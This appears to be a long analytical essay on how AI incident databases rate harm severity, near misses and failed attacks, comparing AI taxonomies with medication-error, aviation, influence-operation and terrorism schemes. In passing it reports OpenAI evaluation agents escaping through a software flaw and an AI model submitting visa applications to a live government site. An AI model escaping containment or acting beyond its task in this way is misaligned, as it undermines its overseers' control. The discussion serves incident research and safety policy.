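| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property or civil liberties "occurred or nearly occurred" | 19 |
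| Moderate | People were "injured (but not killed) or nearly injured" | 12 |
| Severe | A few people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed" | 6 |
| Critical | Many people "were or were almost killed" | At most 1 |
| Unclear | | 16 |

Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that can't detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. Suppose the car runs the light and hits a pedestrian, who breaks her wrist. In a second version, she jumps clear at the last moment. The next table adds two more versions and compares CSETv0 with CSET's later taxonomy.

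| What happened | CSETv0 severity | Later CSET category | People injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits her and breaks her wrist | Moderate | Harm event | 1 |
| She jumps clear of a slow car that might have broken her wrist | Moderate | Near miss | 0 |
| She jumps clear of a fast car that might have killed her | Severe | Near miss | 0 |
| The junction is empty | Probably negligible | Harm issue | 0 |

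The first two events get the same severity level, although only one of them sent anyone to hospital. The third gets a higher level than the first, so sorting by severity would place an event with an unhurt pedestrian above one with an injured pedestrian.

Another CSETv0 field, "Harm nearly missed?", could help to separate actual harm from near misses. Annotators coded 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear, so the field doesn't help with almost half of the records. It doesn't fully solve the problem for the 41 either, because one incident can include both actual harm and a near miss. If a car scratches one pedestrian and narrowly misses killing another, the correct codes are "harm caused" and "severe", and a reader would probably assume that someone was severely injured.

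The counts are also inconsistent. Eight incidents involved a death, but at most seven were rated severe or critical, so at least one fatal incident has a lower rating or none. A plain count of deaths avoids this problem. The later taxonomy has fields for the numbers of deaths and injuries and for whether either is an estimate. But a lost limb and a scraped elbow each count as one injury, so a record still needs a severity rating for injuries.

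### What "Negligible" means in the MIT tracker

The MIT tracker rates each type of harm separately, so no one has to weigh a broken wrist against a privacy violation. Its five-level scale now covers 13 categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. The original ten are based on CSET's work and include physical harm, financial loss, environmental damage and differential treatment. The three newer ones are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

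The lowest level, Negligible, covers both minimal harm and no reported harm of that type. The voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stopped should get Negligible for financial loss, as should a fraud that cost someone a few cents and a chatbot insult that had nothing to do with money.

This makes the distribution of ratings hard to interpret. In an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page noted that only one incident had scored above Negligible for direct environmental damage. It is much more likely that hardly any of the reports mentioned the environment than that AI incidents often do a little environmental damage, as a reader might conclude.

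Averages have the same problem. Suppose 200 of 1,600 incidents involve a financial loss, with an average rating of 3, and the other 1,400 get a 1 because nobody reported a loss. The average for all incidents is 1.25. If 400 incidents had involved losses of the same size, the average would have been 1.5. An analyst might think that the losses were more serious in the second case, when they were only more common. If the rating were left blank when no harm was reported, the average would be 3 in both cases, and the number of rated incidents would show how common losses were.

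An average across categories would be even less useful, because a 3 for property damage isn't necessarily as bad as a 3 for physical harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) doesn't claim that the levels are equivalent across categories.

The tracker rates severity in a separate step. A language model first reads the reports, summarizes the incident, lists the reported harms and classifies the risks. In a second request, the model rates the severity of each harm using only the structured information about those harms. Mylius left out the original reports' commentary at this stage because it had contributed to wrong classifications.

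In the medical scribe incident, such commentary might be a headline about a "devastated" patient, which could push a rating upwards. A list of harms might contain only "false drug history in medical record; patient reported distress". But if the model fails to list the distress, the second step can't correct the omission, and the incident will get Negligible for psychological harm. Separating the steps also doesn't make clear what the levels mean, and two human experts in the tracker's June 2026 pilot reached only "fair" agreement on severity.

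### Medication errors: from potential error to death

Hospitals have used a different kind of scale since the 1990s. The index from NCC MERP (2022), an American council that works to prevent medication errors, has nine categories:

| Category | What happened | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error | No error |
| B | An error occurred but didn't reach the patient | Error, no harm |
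| C | The error reached the patient but caused no harm | Error, no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it | Error, no harm |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment | Error, harm |
| F | Temporary harm that needed a hospital stay, or a longer one | Error, harm |
| G | Permanent harm | Error, harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive | Error, harm |
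| I | Death | Error, death |

Suppose an AI prescribing tool enters ten times the correct dose of a drug. If a pharmacist notices before the patient receives it, the error is category B. If the patient takes it and nurses have to monitor her heart rate overnight, the error is category D. If she dies, it may be category I.

The index covers both potential and actual harm, as CSETv0 does, but puts them in separate categories. Errors in categories A to D caused no harm, and errors in E to I caused or may have caused harm, so a near miss never gets the same letter as an injury. The AI field could easily copy this by removing "or nearly" from each severity level and adding lower levels for events that stopped before anyone was harmed.

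The index contains almost no information about potential harm. A tenfold overdose of a heart drug and a slightly wrong dose of a vitamin are both rated B if the pharmacist catches them. A hospital that wants to know which B errors to investigate first needs a second field that records potential harm.

Anyone adapting the index would need to address two other details. Its definition of harm includes pain and emotional impairment, but its mildest harmful category requires treatment. A headache that passes without treatment is too harmful for category C but not serious enough for category E. The harmful categories also cover errors that "may have contributed to or resulted in" the harm. That wording makes coding easier when a patient was already very ill, but a reader can't tell from category I alone whether the error killed the patient or only might have. An AI record should keep the causal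 link in its own field.

### Influence operations: how far, not why

Influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion, are harder to rate because their main harm is intangible and spread over many people. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, starts from the problem that researchers who expose an operation rarely have reliable information about what it was trying to achieve. His scale therefore uses something they can observe, which is how far the content spread:

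- Category One: one community on one platform;
- Category Two: one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform;
- Category Three: several communities on several platforms;
- Category Four: mainstream media repeat the content;
- Category Five: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it;
- Category Six: it causes a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

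The last category is an exception to the principle because a call for violence is a feature of the content. An operation that called for violence but had no readers could get the same rating as one that changed a government's policy.

OpenAI uses the scale in the reports it publishes after banning accounts. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) assigns Category One to a campaign that used ChatGPT to write posts against American tariffs and technology policy. The posts stayed on one platform and got little or no response. OpenAI still thought the campaign significant because of what it revealed about the operators' intentions. This is a good way to report such a case because it shows both the low rating for spread and the concern about intentions, without letting either change the other.

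The rating is less useful for judging how many people an operation reached. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank with a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the think tank's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. Most of the operation's social media posts got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

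Another operation defended an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and got fewer than ten reactions per post. But regional news sites appear to have published some of its articles, so OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) puts it at the low end of Category Four. The higher category reflects the content's spread to news media and doesn't establish that more people read it or that it changed anyone's mind.

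The scale also fits some operations badly. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial service had used Claude to run fake social media personas for political clients. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* recounts that Anthropic called for new ways to evaluate operations that work by building relationships and joining communities. A fake persona that befriends ten legislative aides might affect a law and still be rated Category One. For such an operation, a record should list the people contacted and any decision they changed, and mark the effect "unknown" if nobody has investigated it.

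### Harm that builds up slowly or across many people

Some harms are hard to record because they don't occur in a single event. Paeth and colleagues discuss a case in which YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more election-fraud content to users who were already the most skeptical of the election. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, but the combined effect could damage public debate.

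Small harms can also add up to a large one. Suppose a faulty AI hiring form wastes 20 minutes for each of a million applicants. Such a minor inconvenience is negligible under CSETv0, but together the applicants lose about 333,000 hours, or 38 years. A single record rated "negligible" would be misleading, and it would be impractical to create a million separate ones. Recording both the typical loss and the number of people affected in one record would let readers calculate the total.

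Other harms appear late. The medical scribe's false note could still affect the patient's treatment years later if nobody corrects it. In the Dutch scandal, Paeth and colleagues found it unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use and when the harm to families could be said to have ended. A harm entry should include the date of the latest information and whether the harm is continuing, because a reader may otherwise mistake an early count for a final one.

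The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its scale misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to AI. When a company hires two fewer clerks because of a chatbot, the news rarely reports it, and the people it would have hired don't know they missed a job. Researchers need employment statistics and surveys to detect this kind of harm, so the absence of job losses from an incident database is very weak evidence that they aren't happening.

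### "None", "none reported" and "unknown"

A blank or a zero in a harm field can have several meanings. In CSETv0, annotators marked "Human lives lost" as false if there was no evidence of any deaths. The 92 incidents with this code may therefore include some in which an investigator confirmed that everybody survived and others in which the articles didn't discuss the matter. Three codes would separate the possibilities:

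| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Somebody in a position to know checked and found no harm | A bank confirms that no money left the account |
| None reported | The sources don't mention this type of harm, and nothing in them suggests it | An article about a misdirected invoice doesn't mention any injuries |
| Unknown | The circumstances suggest that harm may have occurred, but nobody has established whether it did | Distress to the victim of the stopped voice-cloning scam |

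One of OpenAI's cases from February 2026 belongs in the third row. People who were probably in mainland China used ChatGPT to draft emails to American state officials and policy analysts, apparently to recruit them through a fake consulting firm. OpenAI found no evidence that the operators got any replies, but it couldn't determine whether they had sent the emails. Its findings therefore don't support entering "none" for harm.

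A missing report matters more for some types of harm than for others. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 incidents kill someone and that journalists mention the deaths in 49 of them. Of the 951 incidents with no reported death, only one was fatal, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that 500 of the same 1,000 incidents cause serious distress, but journalists mention it in only 100. Of the 900 incidents with no reported distress, 400 caused it, or about 44%. Treating "none reported" as zero would therefore be a small mistake for deaths but a large one for distress.

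## Near misses and failed attempts

An industrial robot swings its arm towards a worker, and a colleague cuts the power in time. A scammer calls a pensioner with a cloned voice, and a bank employee stops the transfer. Neither event causes an injury or a financial loss.

The robot's movement is an interrupted accident, while the call is a failed attempt, a deliberate act that did not cause the intended harm. Databases often label both "near miss", even though the scammer, unlike the robot, may soon target someone else.

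### Why the lessons don't carry over

If engineers find that a faulty sensor made a robot's arm swing, they can replace that sensor in every robot of the same model. A fault has no intent, so it won't adapt to get around the repair. As long as people use the robots in much the same way, the number of near misses before the repair is also a fair guide to how many would have happened without it.

Attackers respond to defences. In December 2001, Richard Reid tried to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami, and airports began checking shoes. In 2006, British police broke up a plot to carry liquid explosives onto transatlantic flights in drinks bottles, and airports restricted liquids. In 2009, a passenger on a flight to Detroit had explosives in his underwear, and in 2010 plotters sent bombs as air cargo inside printer cartridges. No aircraft crashed in these cases. But the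 later plotters chose hiding places that the existing checks didn't cover, so a perfect record at checking shoes would have been little help in predicting the next attempt.

Trends in failed attacks are harder to interpret than trends in accidental near misses. If a bank records fewer failed voice-cloning scams this year, the scammers may have given up, moved to another bank, or started succeeding without anyone noticing. A fall in robot near misses could also be misleading, for example if workers stop reporting them, but the robots would not be trying to avoid detection.

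Near misses and failed attempts also call for different rules on publishing details. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, notes that sharing information about security weaknesses carries risks, whereas sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning. A robot manufacturer can safely publish details about its sensor, but a bank that publishes the exact question that exposed a scammer helps the next scammer rehearse an answer.

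AI agents complicate this division. OpenAI's agents had no apparent aim beyond completing their evaluation, but an engineer who fixed the software flaw they escaped through could not have assumed they would stop looking for another. In this respect they were more like an attacker than a faulty robot arm, even though nobody wanted the break-in.

It would therefore help to record whether the person or system that was stopped could try again by another route. The scammer and the agents could, but the robot arm could not. This is often easier to establish than intent, which Gomez and colleagues left out of their criteria for escalating incidents, partly because responders can rarely determine it in the first hours.

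### When has an attack failed?

An attack can go as planned and hurt nobody, or miss its target and kill a bystander. The Global Terrorism Database, built by researchers at the University of Maryland to cover more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, defines success separately from harm. Under its codebook, an attack counts as successful if the attackers carried out that type of attack, whether or not it served their wider goals. For example, a bombing succeeds if the bomb explodes. Assassinations are an exception and succeed only if the intended target dies.

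| Event | Entry in the Global Terrorism Database | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb explodes in an empty office at night | Successful bombing | 0 |
| A gunman shoots at a minister but kills a bodyguard | Unsuccessful assassination | 1 |
| Reid's shoe bomb fails to explode | Unsuccessful bombing | 0 |
| Police arrest plotters who are still buying chemicals | None | 0 |

Deaths and injuries have their own fields, so a reader can find the unsuccessful attack that killed someone and the successful one that didn't.

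The last row follows from the database's rule that a foiled plot counts only if the attackers were "out the door", on their way to carry out the attack. Planning, scouting a target and buying supplies aren't enough. This keeps out vague talk and disputed conspiracies, but it also makes the success rate hard to interpret. Suppose police stop 60 of 100 plots early, and 30 of the other 40 succeed. The database shows a success rate of 75%, although only 30% of the plots succeeded. The next year, police stop 80 of 100 plots early, and 16 of the other 20 succeed. The recorded success rate rises to 80%, even though the number of successful attacks falls from 30 to 16.

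The AI Incident Database has a similar threshold for fraud. According to Atherton and McGregor, an incident can begin when a scammer uses deceptive AI material against a target, even if no money changes hands. Attacks that exploit software must involve a real target in a documented chain of events where harm was credible. A laboratory demonstration does not meet this standard, and neither would the recruitment emails that people in China drafted with ChatGPT, unless someone established that they had sent them.

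A plot that police stop early can still be worth studying. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, which the authorities disrupted. Under the criteria, the case needed no international response. That was reasonable on the evidence, since nobody had confirmed that AI played a part and the accused already had basic knowledge of toxicology. But the case would become important if investigators later found that a chatbot had helped. A database could keep such a case without counting it as an attack if it had a field for the stage reached, such as "planned", "launched" or "took effect".

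### The AI Incident Database's rule on near harm

The October 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor sets two conditions for near harm. The AI system must have helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and a factor independent of the system must have prevented that harm. A built-in safeguard that works as designed usually doesn't count as an independent factor.

In the guide's example of near harm, a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If a robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that usually isn't near harm. Hoffmann and Frase similarly define near misses as cases in which only "randomness, luck, or atypical intervention" prevented the harm. Paeth and colleagues give the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, where factors in the environment prevented a crash.

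Under the rule, successful safeguards leave no incident record. Suppose one robot makes 1,000 dangerous movements a year and its automatic stop catches 990 of them. A second robot has no automatic stop and makes 20 dangerous movements. At most 10 events involving the first robot can enter the database, compared with 20 for the second. The second robot looks more dangerous, and it was that year, but the first robot's safety depends almost entirely on one device. If a software update disabled the device, workers would face 1,000 dangerous movements a year instead of 10, and the database would not have shown that risk beforehand. Nobody could calculate the device's 1% failure rate from the database either, because it omits the 990 successes.

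The guide doesn't explain why it excludes cases where safeguards worked, but the most likely reason is to keep routine containment out of the database. It warns editors against setting the threshold so low that every software defect becomes an incident, and against treating every blocked probe of a computer system as near harm. McGregor and colleagues also point out that each incident takes an editor's time and leads to further investigation and classification, so a separate entry for every event would soon overwhelm the staff. A popular chatbot, for example, might refuse thousands of harmful requests in a day.

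Excluding automatic stops is a good rule for a database that relies on public reports. Journalists rarely hear about a robot that stopped itself, so the editors lose few records. The manufacturer has the logs and should not copy the rule. It could publish a one-line summary of the year, such as "990 automatic stops, 8 interventions by workers, 2 injuries", which would give outsiders the missing information without 990 new entries.

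The line between inside and outside an AI system is less clear than the robot examples suggest, because the guide says a system can include human operators and an organization's workflow as well as software. A passing worker who cuts the power is clearly outside the system, but someone employed to watch the robot and press the stop button is arguably a built-in safeguard. Pressing the same button might therefore be near harm in one factory and routine containment in another. Editors would have the same difficulty with a safety driver who takes over from a self-driving car.

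The guide also counts failed attacks more readily. An attempt to exploit a system can be near harm if a "failed step" prevented the outcome, and that step could be the attacker's own mistake. An attack that fails because of a typing error may qualify, but the same attack probably won't if the system's filter blocks it. This makes sense as a measure of luck, since the attacker can correct a typing error in seconds. But an analyst who studied only the attacks in the database would see mostly those that the built-in defences had missed, and might conclude that such defences rarely work.

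### What aviation and medicine collect

Aviation authorities collect many events that the AI Incident Database would leave out, and then decide which to investigate. Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation defines a "serious incident" as one in which there was a high probability of an accident. According to a note in the annex, quoted in Godley (2020), the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result".

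The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) explains how to apply this definition. Countries must investigate serious incidents involving aircraft over 2,250 kilograms. Investigators use a simplified version of the ARMS method to rate the defences that remained between the event and a credible accident as either effective or limited. For example, if collision warning systems keep two aircraft apart, the defences were probably effective and the event is an ordinary incident. If the aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other before the controller notices, it is a serious incident.

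A safeguard that works as designed therefore lowers the event's category, but the event still counts. The method still depends on judgement, and countries have some discretion. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reports a suspicion that countries investigate too few serious incidents, based on how few serious incident reports ICAO holds compared with accident reports.

The United States also has a confidential system for people who want to report their own mistakes. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces it to December 1, 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Washington's Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline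 warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. NASA was given the job because pilots might not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. Analysts remove anything that could identify the person who filed a report, and send alerts about hazards to organizations that can fix them. The system has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports.

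Pilots also get some legal protection. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule, the agency can't use these reports to punish anyone, except for information about accidents or crimes. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, someone whose violation comes to light in another way can still avoid a penalty, but only if the violation was inadvertent, they sent in a report within 10 days, and they have no violation on record from the previous five years. The protection therefore covers mistakes but not deliberate violations such as smuggling.

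Medical reporting systems record more of the cases in which safeguards worked. Category B of the NCC MERP index, for example, covers a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches in time. Japan's national programme for collecting near misses in hospitals also includes errors that staff notice before carrying out a treatment. An editor who applied the AI Incident Database's rule might treat the pharmacist's catch as routine containment, because checking prescriptions is part of a pharmacist's job.

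Hospitals have a good reason to collect near misses. If pharmacists catch 50 tenfold overdoses from the same AI prescribing tool in a month, the tool probably has a problem with decimal points, and the hospital can fix it before a pharmacist misses one. Hospitals also have staff who can write the reports, and they know how many prescriptions the tool produced, so they can calculate an error rate. Volunteers who work from news articles don't have such staff or usage counts.

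If a lawyer finds an invented citation in a private draft of an AI-written legal document, Atherton and McGregor would normally call it a product error or an issue. It becomes an incident when the document enters a consequential legal process, such as when the lawyer files it in court. A law firm that wanted to know whether its AI tool was safe would need to count both the errors caught in drafts and those that became incidents.

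### Do people learn from near misses?

Collecting near misses is only useful if people treat them as warnings. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, 2008) tested whether they do.

In one experiment, students, NASA staff and space-industry contractors read about a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager skipped a peer review and didn't investigate a possible design flaw. These decisions were the same for everyone, but each participant read one of three endings:

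- The mission went well.
- The flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a helpful position.
- The flaw caused the same problem, and the spacecraft was lost because the sun happened to be in an unhelpful position.

Participants apparently treated the near miss as a success. They rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the loss. Only luck separated the near miss from the loss, so a fair judge would have given the manager the same rating for both.

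In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive when a severe dust storm was forecast. Everyone received the same odds that a storm would wreck the rover. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged, and they were more willing to drive. The danger felt smaller to them even though they knew the odds hadn't changed.

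This was a mistake because the participants already knew the odds. In real life people usually don't, so surviving is some evidence that the risk is lower than they thought. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that each storm has a 40% or a 5% chance of destroying a rover, for an average of 22.5%. If the rover survives three storms, the lower figure becomes much more plausible, and the engineer's estimate should fall to about 12%. It can therefore be rational to feel a little safer after a near miss, but it is a mistake to ignore how close the escape was. If the third storm had torn off half a wheel, the engineer should become more worried, even though the rover survived.

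The way people describe a near miss seems to strongly affect how they respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. An incident summary that ends with "no harm was reported" encourages the first interpretation, while the equally accurate "an employee stopped a $20,000 transfer shortly before it went through" encourages the second.

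In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They compared each airline with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between airlines. Airlines became safer after their own accidents and after those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear signs of serious danger. This suggests that learning from near misses can prevent accidents, but that people may ignore the less obvious ones, which they most need a database to notice.

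Other evidence comes from industry. Wei and Heim cite a 1999 study by Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke for the claim that reducing the number of near misses can also reduce the number of harmful events. This is plausible if a company fixes the causes of its near misses. But a company can also reduce the number it records by making employees afraid to report them, and then the accidents would continue. NASA's anniversary newsletter describes the number of accidents prevented by its own reporting system as "unknowable".

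### Heinrich's triangle

Many safety managers learned a simpler argument for counting near misses, that small events predict large ones in a fixed ratio. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed it in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Frank Bird produced another version in 1969 from about 1.75 million accident reports by 297 companies. His ratio was one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. The near-miss figure came from interviews with workers, not from the accident reports.

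There are good reasons to doubt that a regulator could use the ratio to calculate how many deaths to expect from a count of harmless chatbot errors, or that a company could prevent deaths by reducing errors of any kind. Both would be possible if the ratio were a law of nature.

Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who reviewed Heinrich's work in 2011, could not find the records behind the ratio. Heinrich described it as applying to accidents of the same kind involving the same person, but later users applied it much more broadly.

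The ratio of harmless events to harmful ones also varies with the hazard. Contact with a high-voltage cable kills far more often than a trip on the stairs. Suppose that in one year a company's chatbot gives customers the wrong opening hours 3,000 times, and its medical tool suggests 30 dangerous doses, one of which kills a patient. If the company halves the chatbot's errors, the number of harmless events falls by almost half, but the risk of another death stays the same.

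Minor and fatal events sometimes move in opposite directions. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, found a negative correlation between accidents and deaths in the Finnish construction industry. Barnett and Wang (2000) found that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have a lower risk of passenger deaths. This may be because careful airlines report more incidents. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken its improving record on personal injuries for evidence that the refinery's processes were safe.

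The triangle still has some support. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 workplaces and found that those with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death later. More severe incidents were better predictors than milder ones, as the triangle would suggest. But whether the triangle appeared depended on how they divided incidents by severity.

It is reasonable to conclude that minor events can be a warning of major ones with the same cause, but that no single ratio of minor to major events applies in every case. An AI database should therefore group near misses by how they could have caused harm. Fifty cases in which an AI agent nearly deleted a company's files are useful evidence about the risk that an agent will delete files, but almost no evidence about the risk that a chatbot will encourage a suicide.

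None of this applies well to attacks, because even a stable ratio of failed to successful scams would change once scammers found a better method.

### Near-miss reporting for general-purpose AI

Wei and Heim examined how nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare, report incidents, and drew lessons for an American reporting system for general-purpose AI. They recommend that governments and industry bodies consider letting employees, users and other members of the public report near misses, either through a separate system or alongside reports of harm. Most near-miss systems are voluntary. Wei and Heim found a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since they caused no harm.

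Wei and Heim's definition of a near miss is close to the AI Incident Database's, because the harm generally fails to occur due to circumstances beyond the system's control. Their example is a political deepfake that social media platforms remove before it spreads. If its maker wanted to deceive voters, this is a failed attempt, and they may try again with a different video. Their analysis excludes attacks on AI systems but not the misuse of AI against other people, so their near misses would still need a field that separates accidents from attempts.

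The main attraction of near misses is that there are so many of them, which is also their main drawback. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another source they cite estimates that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Heinrich's ratio uses the same number, but there is no particular reason to expect it for AI.

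If there were 300 near misses for each of the roughly 1,700 incidents in the AI Incident Database, editors would have about 510,000 more events to process. At 20 minutes each, that would take more than 90 years of full-time work. Wei and Heim warn that a low reporting threshold can overwhelm a system with reports of little use, and that complaints about products can crowd out safety problems. They didn't carry out a full cost-benefit analysis, and they acknowledge that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

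A system could reduce the burden by examining only a few reports in depth, as NASA does when it issues one alert for every few hundred reports. A suitable test, suggested by Gomez and colleagues, is whether the near miss revealed a type of failure that could affect other systems or countries. The exposed database they examined, on the AI agent platform Moltbook, passed because other platforms might have the same weakness. Researchers had accessed it in less than three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. A chatbot's one-off arithmetic mistake, caught by an accountant, would probably fail the test.

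Reporting can also expose people to legal risk. In a survey of healthcare workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if lawyers could not obtain them for use in court. Anonymous reporting helps, but some people still fear exposure, and investigators can't ask them follow-up questions. A confidential system is a compromise in which a few trusted staff know who sent the report. Wei and Heim also found that systems rarely succeed at both encouraging learning and punishing wrongdoing, because people won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it.

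People who report failed attacks need different protection from people who report accidents that were stopped in time. An engineer who reports such an accident may be admitting a mistake, so a promise not to punish honest errors removes the main reason to stay silent. The person who reports a failed attack is usually the target or the company whose product the attacker used. They are more likely to worry about lawsuits, embarrassed customers and revealing a weakness to other attackers. Immunity for the attacker would not address these worries, but keeping the technical details secret until the company has fixed the weakness might persuade it to report.

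Even good protections may not persuade companies to join a reporting system. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system and also chose NASA to run its version, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers might be just as reluctant. Wei and Heim note that these developers compete fiercely, share little about their models and have almost no unions, which help run some of the aviation programmes. A close relationship between developers and a regulator, like the one in aviation, could also give the developers too much influence over the rules.

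McGregor and colleagues suggest an incentive to report that doesn't depend on goodwill. A law that punishes companies for hiding incidents could waive the penalty for those that report an event in a lower category before anyone has decided whether it was an incident. A company unsure whether its agent had caused harm could then report first and argue about the classification later.

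## Putting the fields together, and how far coders agree

Several groups have proposed complete formats for AI incident records. Perset and colleagues wrote the OECD's 29 criteria for incidents and hazards of any kind. In a January 2025 CSET publication, Dixon and Frase listed the key components that a mandatory report should contain. Bieringer and colleagues concentrated on attacks on AI systems, and Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, adapted the idea to AI agents with input from 23 experts. Sidhu and colleagues drew up a template after comparing several existing formats. The table lists each format's fields for intent, capability and harm.

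| Format | What was someone aiming at? | What could have happened? | What did happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD criteria | A box for unintended or wrongful use; "overreliance and intentional misuse" as one link between the AI and the incident | "Hazard" and "serious hazard", as options in the severity field | Severity, harm type, losses, deaths, injuries, number affected |
| CSET components | No separate component in Sidhu and colleagues' summary | Near misses count as incidents; technical documents and context | Type and severity of harm, who suffered it, whether anyone can remedy it |
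| Bieringer and colleagues | Whether somebody deliberately attacked the system; intended and actual use | Access, security measures and fail-safes, but no worst outcome | Harm type, broken rules, effect on the system's security |
| Pustozerova and colleagues | Who started the task and who passed it on, but no motive | Autonomy and tools that the design allowed, but no worst outcome | Tools used and actions taken, but no harm |
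| Sidhu and colleagues | Intended and actual use, but no motive | Known safeguards and level of autonomy, but no worst outcome | Harm types, users and non-users affected, economic damage |

The OECD's mandatory severity field has five named options, from "hazard" to "disaster", and a reporter can tick more than one. For the voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stopped, a reporter could tick "serious hazard" for the $20,000 and "incident" for the victim's distress. A reader would see both ticks without knowing which harm each referred to. The framework also puts different aims into one category. "Overreliance and intentional misuse" covers both a doctor who accepts an AI tool's wrong treatment suggestion and somebody who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent.

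Bieringer and colleagues' format has the clearest field for intent. The coder enters whether there is evidence that somebody purposely targeted the system's security. The field doesn't record what the attacker wanted, so a thief who sold a stolen Instagram account and an activist who posted slogans on one would get the same entry. Other fields cover who had access to which parts of the system, which security measures were in place, and whether the attacker got around them. Those are most of the facts a coder needs to estimate potential harm. But the format excludes near misses, because its definition of an AI security incident requires harm. It also doesn't cover criminals who use AI against other people, as in the voice-cloning scam.

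Pustozerova and colleagues' proposal for agents is the best at separating what a system could do from what it did. Its 17 elements include the autonomy the design allowed and the autonomy the agent exercised, with separate entries for the tools the agent had and the tools it used. If an agent could have deleted a company's files but only read them, the record would include both facts. The elements also include the chain of delegation, from the first person or agent to the last, which helps establish whose aim an action served. The list has no entry for harm, so it would work better as a supplement to another format than as a replacement.

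Sidhu and colleagues' template counts affected users and non-users separately. In the Dutch benefits scandal, a form that counted only users would have recorded no victims, because the accused families weren't users of the tax authority's risk model. However, the template defines an incident's end as the date the system returned to normal, which can come before the harm ends. Meta might repair its support assistant in an afternoon, for example, and leave an account's owner locked out for another month.

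Adding more fields doesn't necessarily fill these gaps. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes 30 fields, with eight for different types of harm but none for intent or potential harm.

### An illustrative record

The ten-field record below is an illustration that combines parts of these formats, and no database uses it. In the invented court case, a lawyer uses an AI tool to draft a brief, the tool makes up a precedent, and the lawyer files the brief without checking it. The second column describes an Instagram account that hackers took over through Meta's assistant and offered for sale. The third describes the 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted to a live government website. The severity and confidence ratings are also illustrative.

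| Field | Invented citation | Stolen account | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose aim | The lawyer's | The hackers' | The AI model's (apparent aim) |
| Aim | Win the case | Take over the account and sell it | Complete a form-filling task |
| Evidence for the aim | The lawyer's statement to the judge; medium confidence | The takeover and the offer for sale; high confidence | Press accounts of the model's actions; medium confidence |
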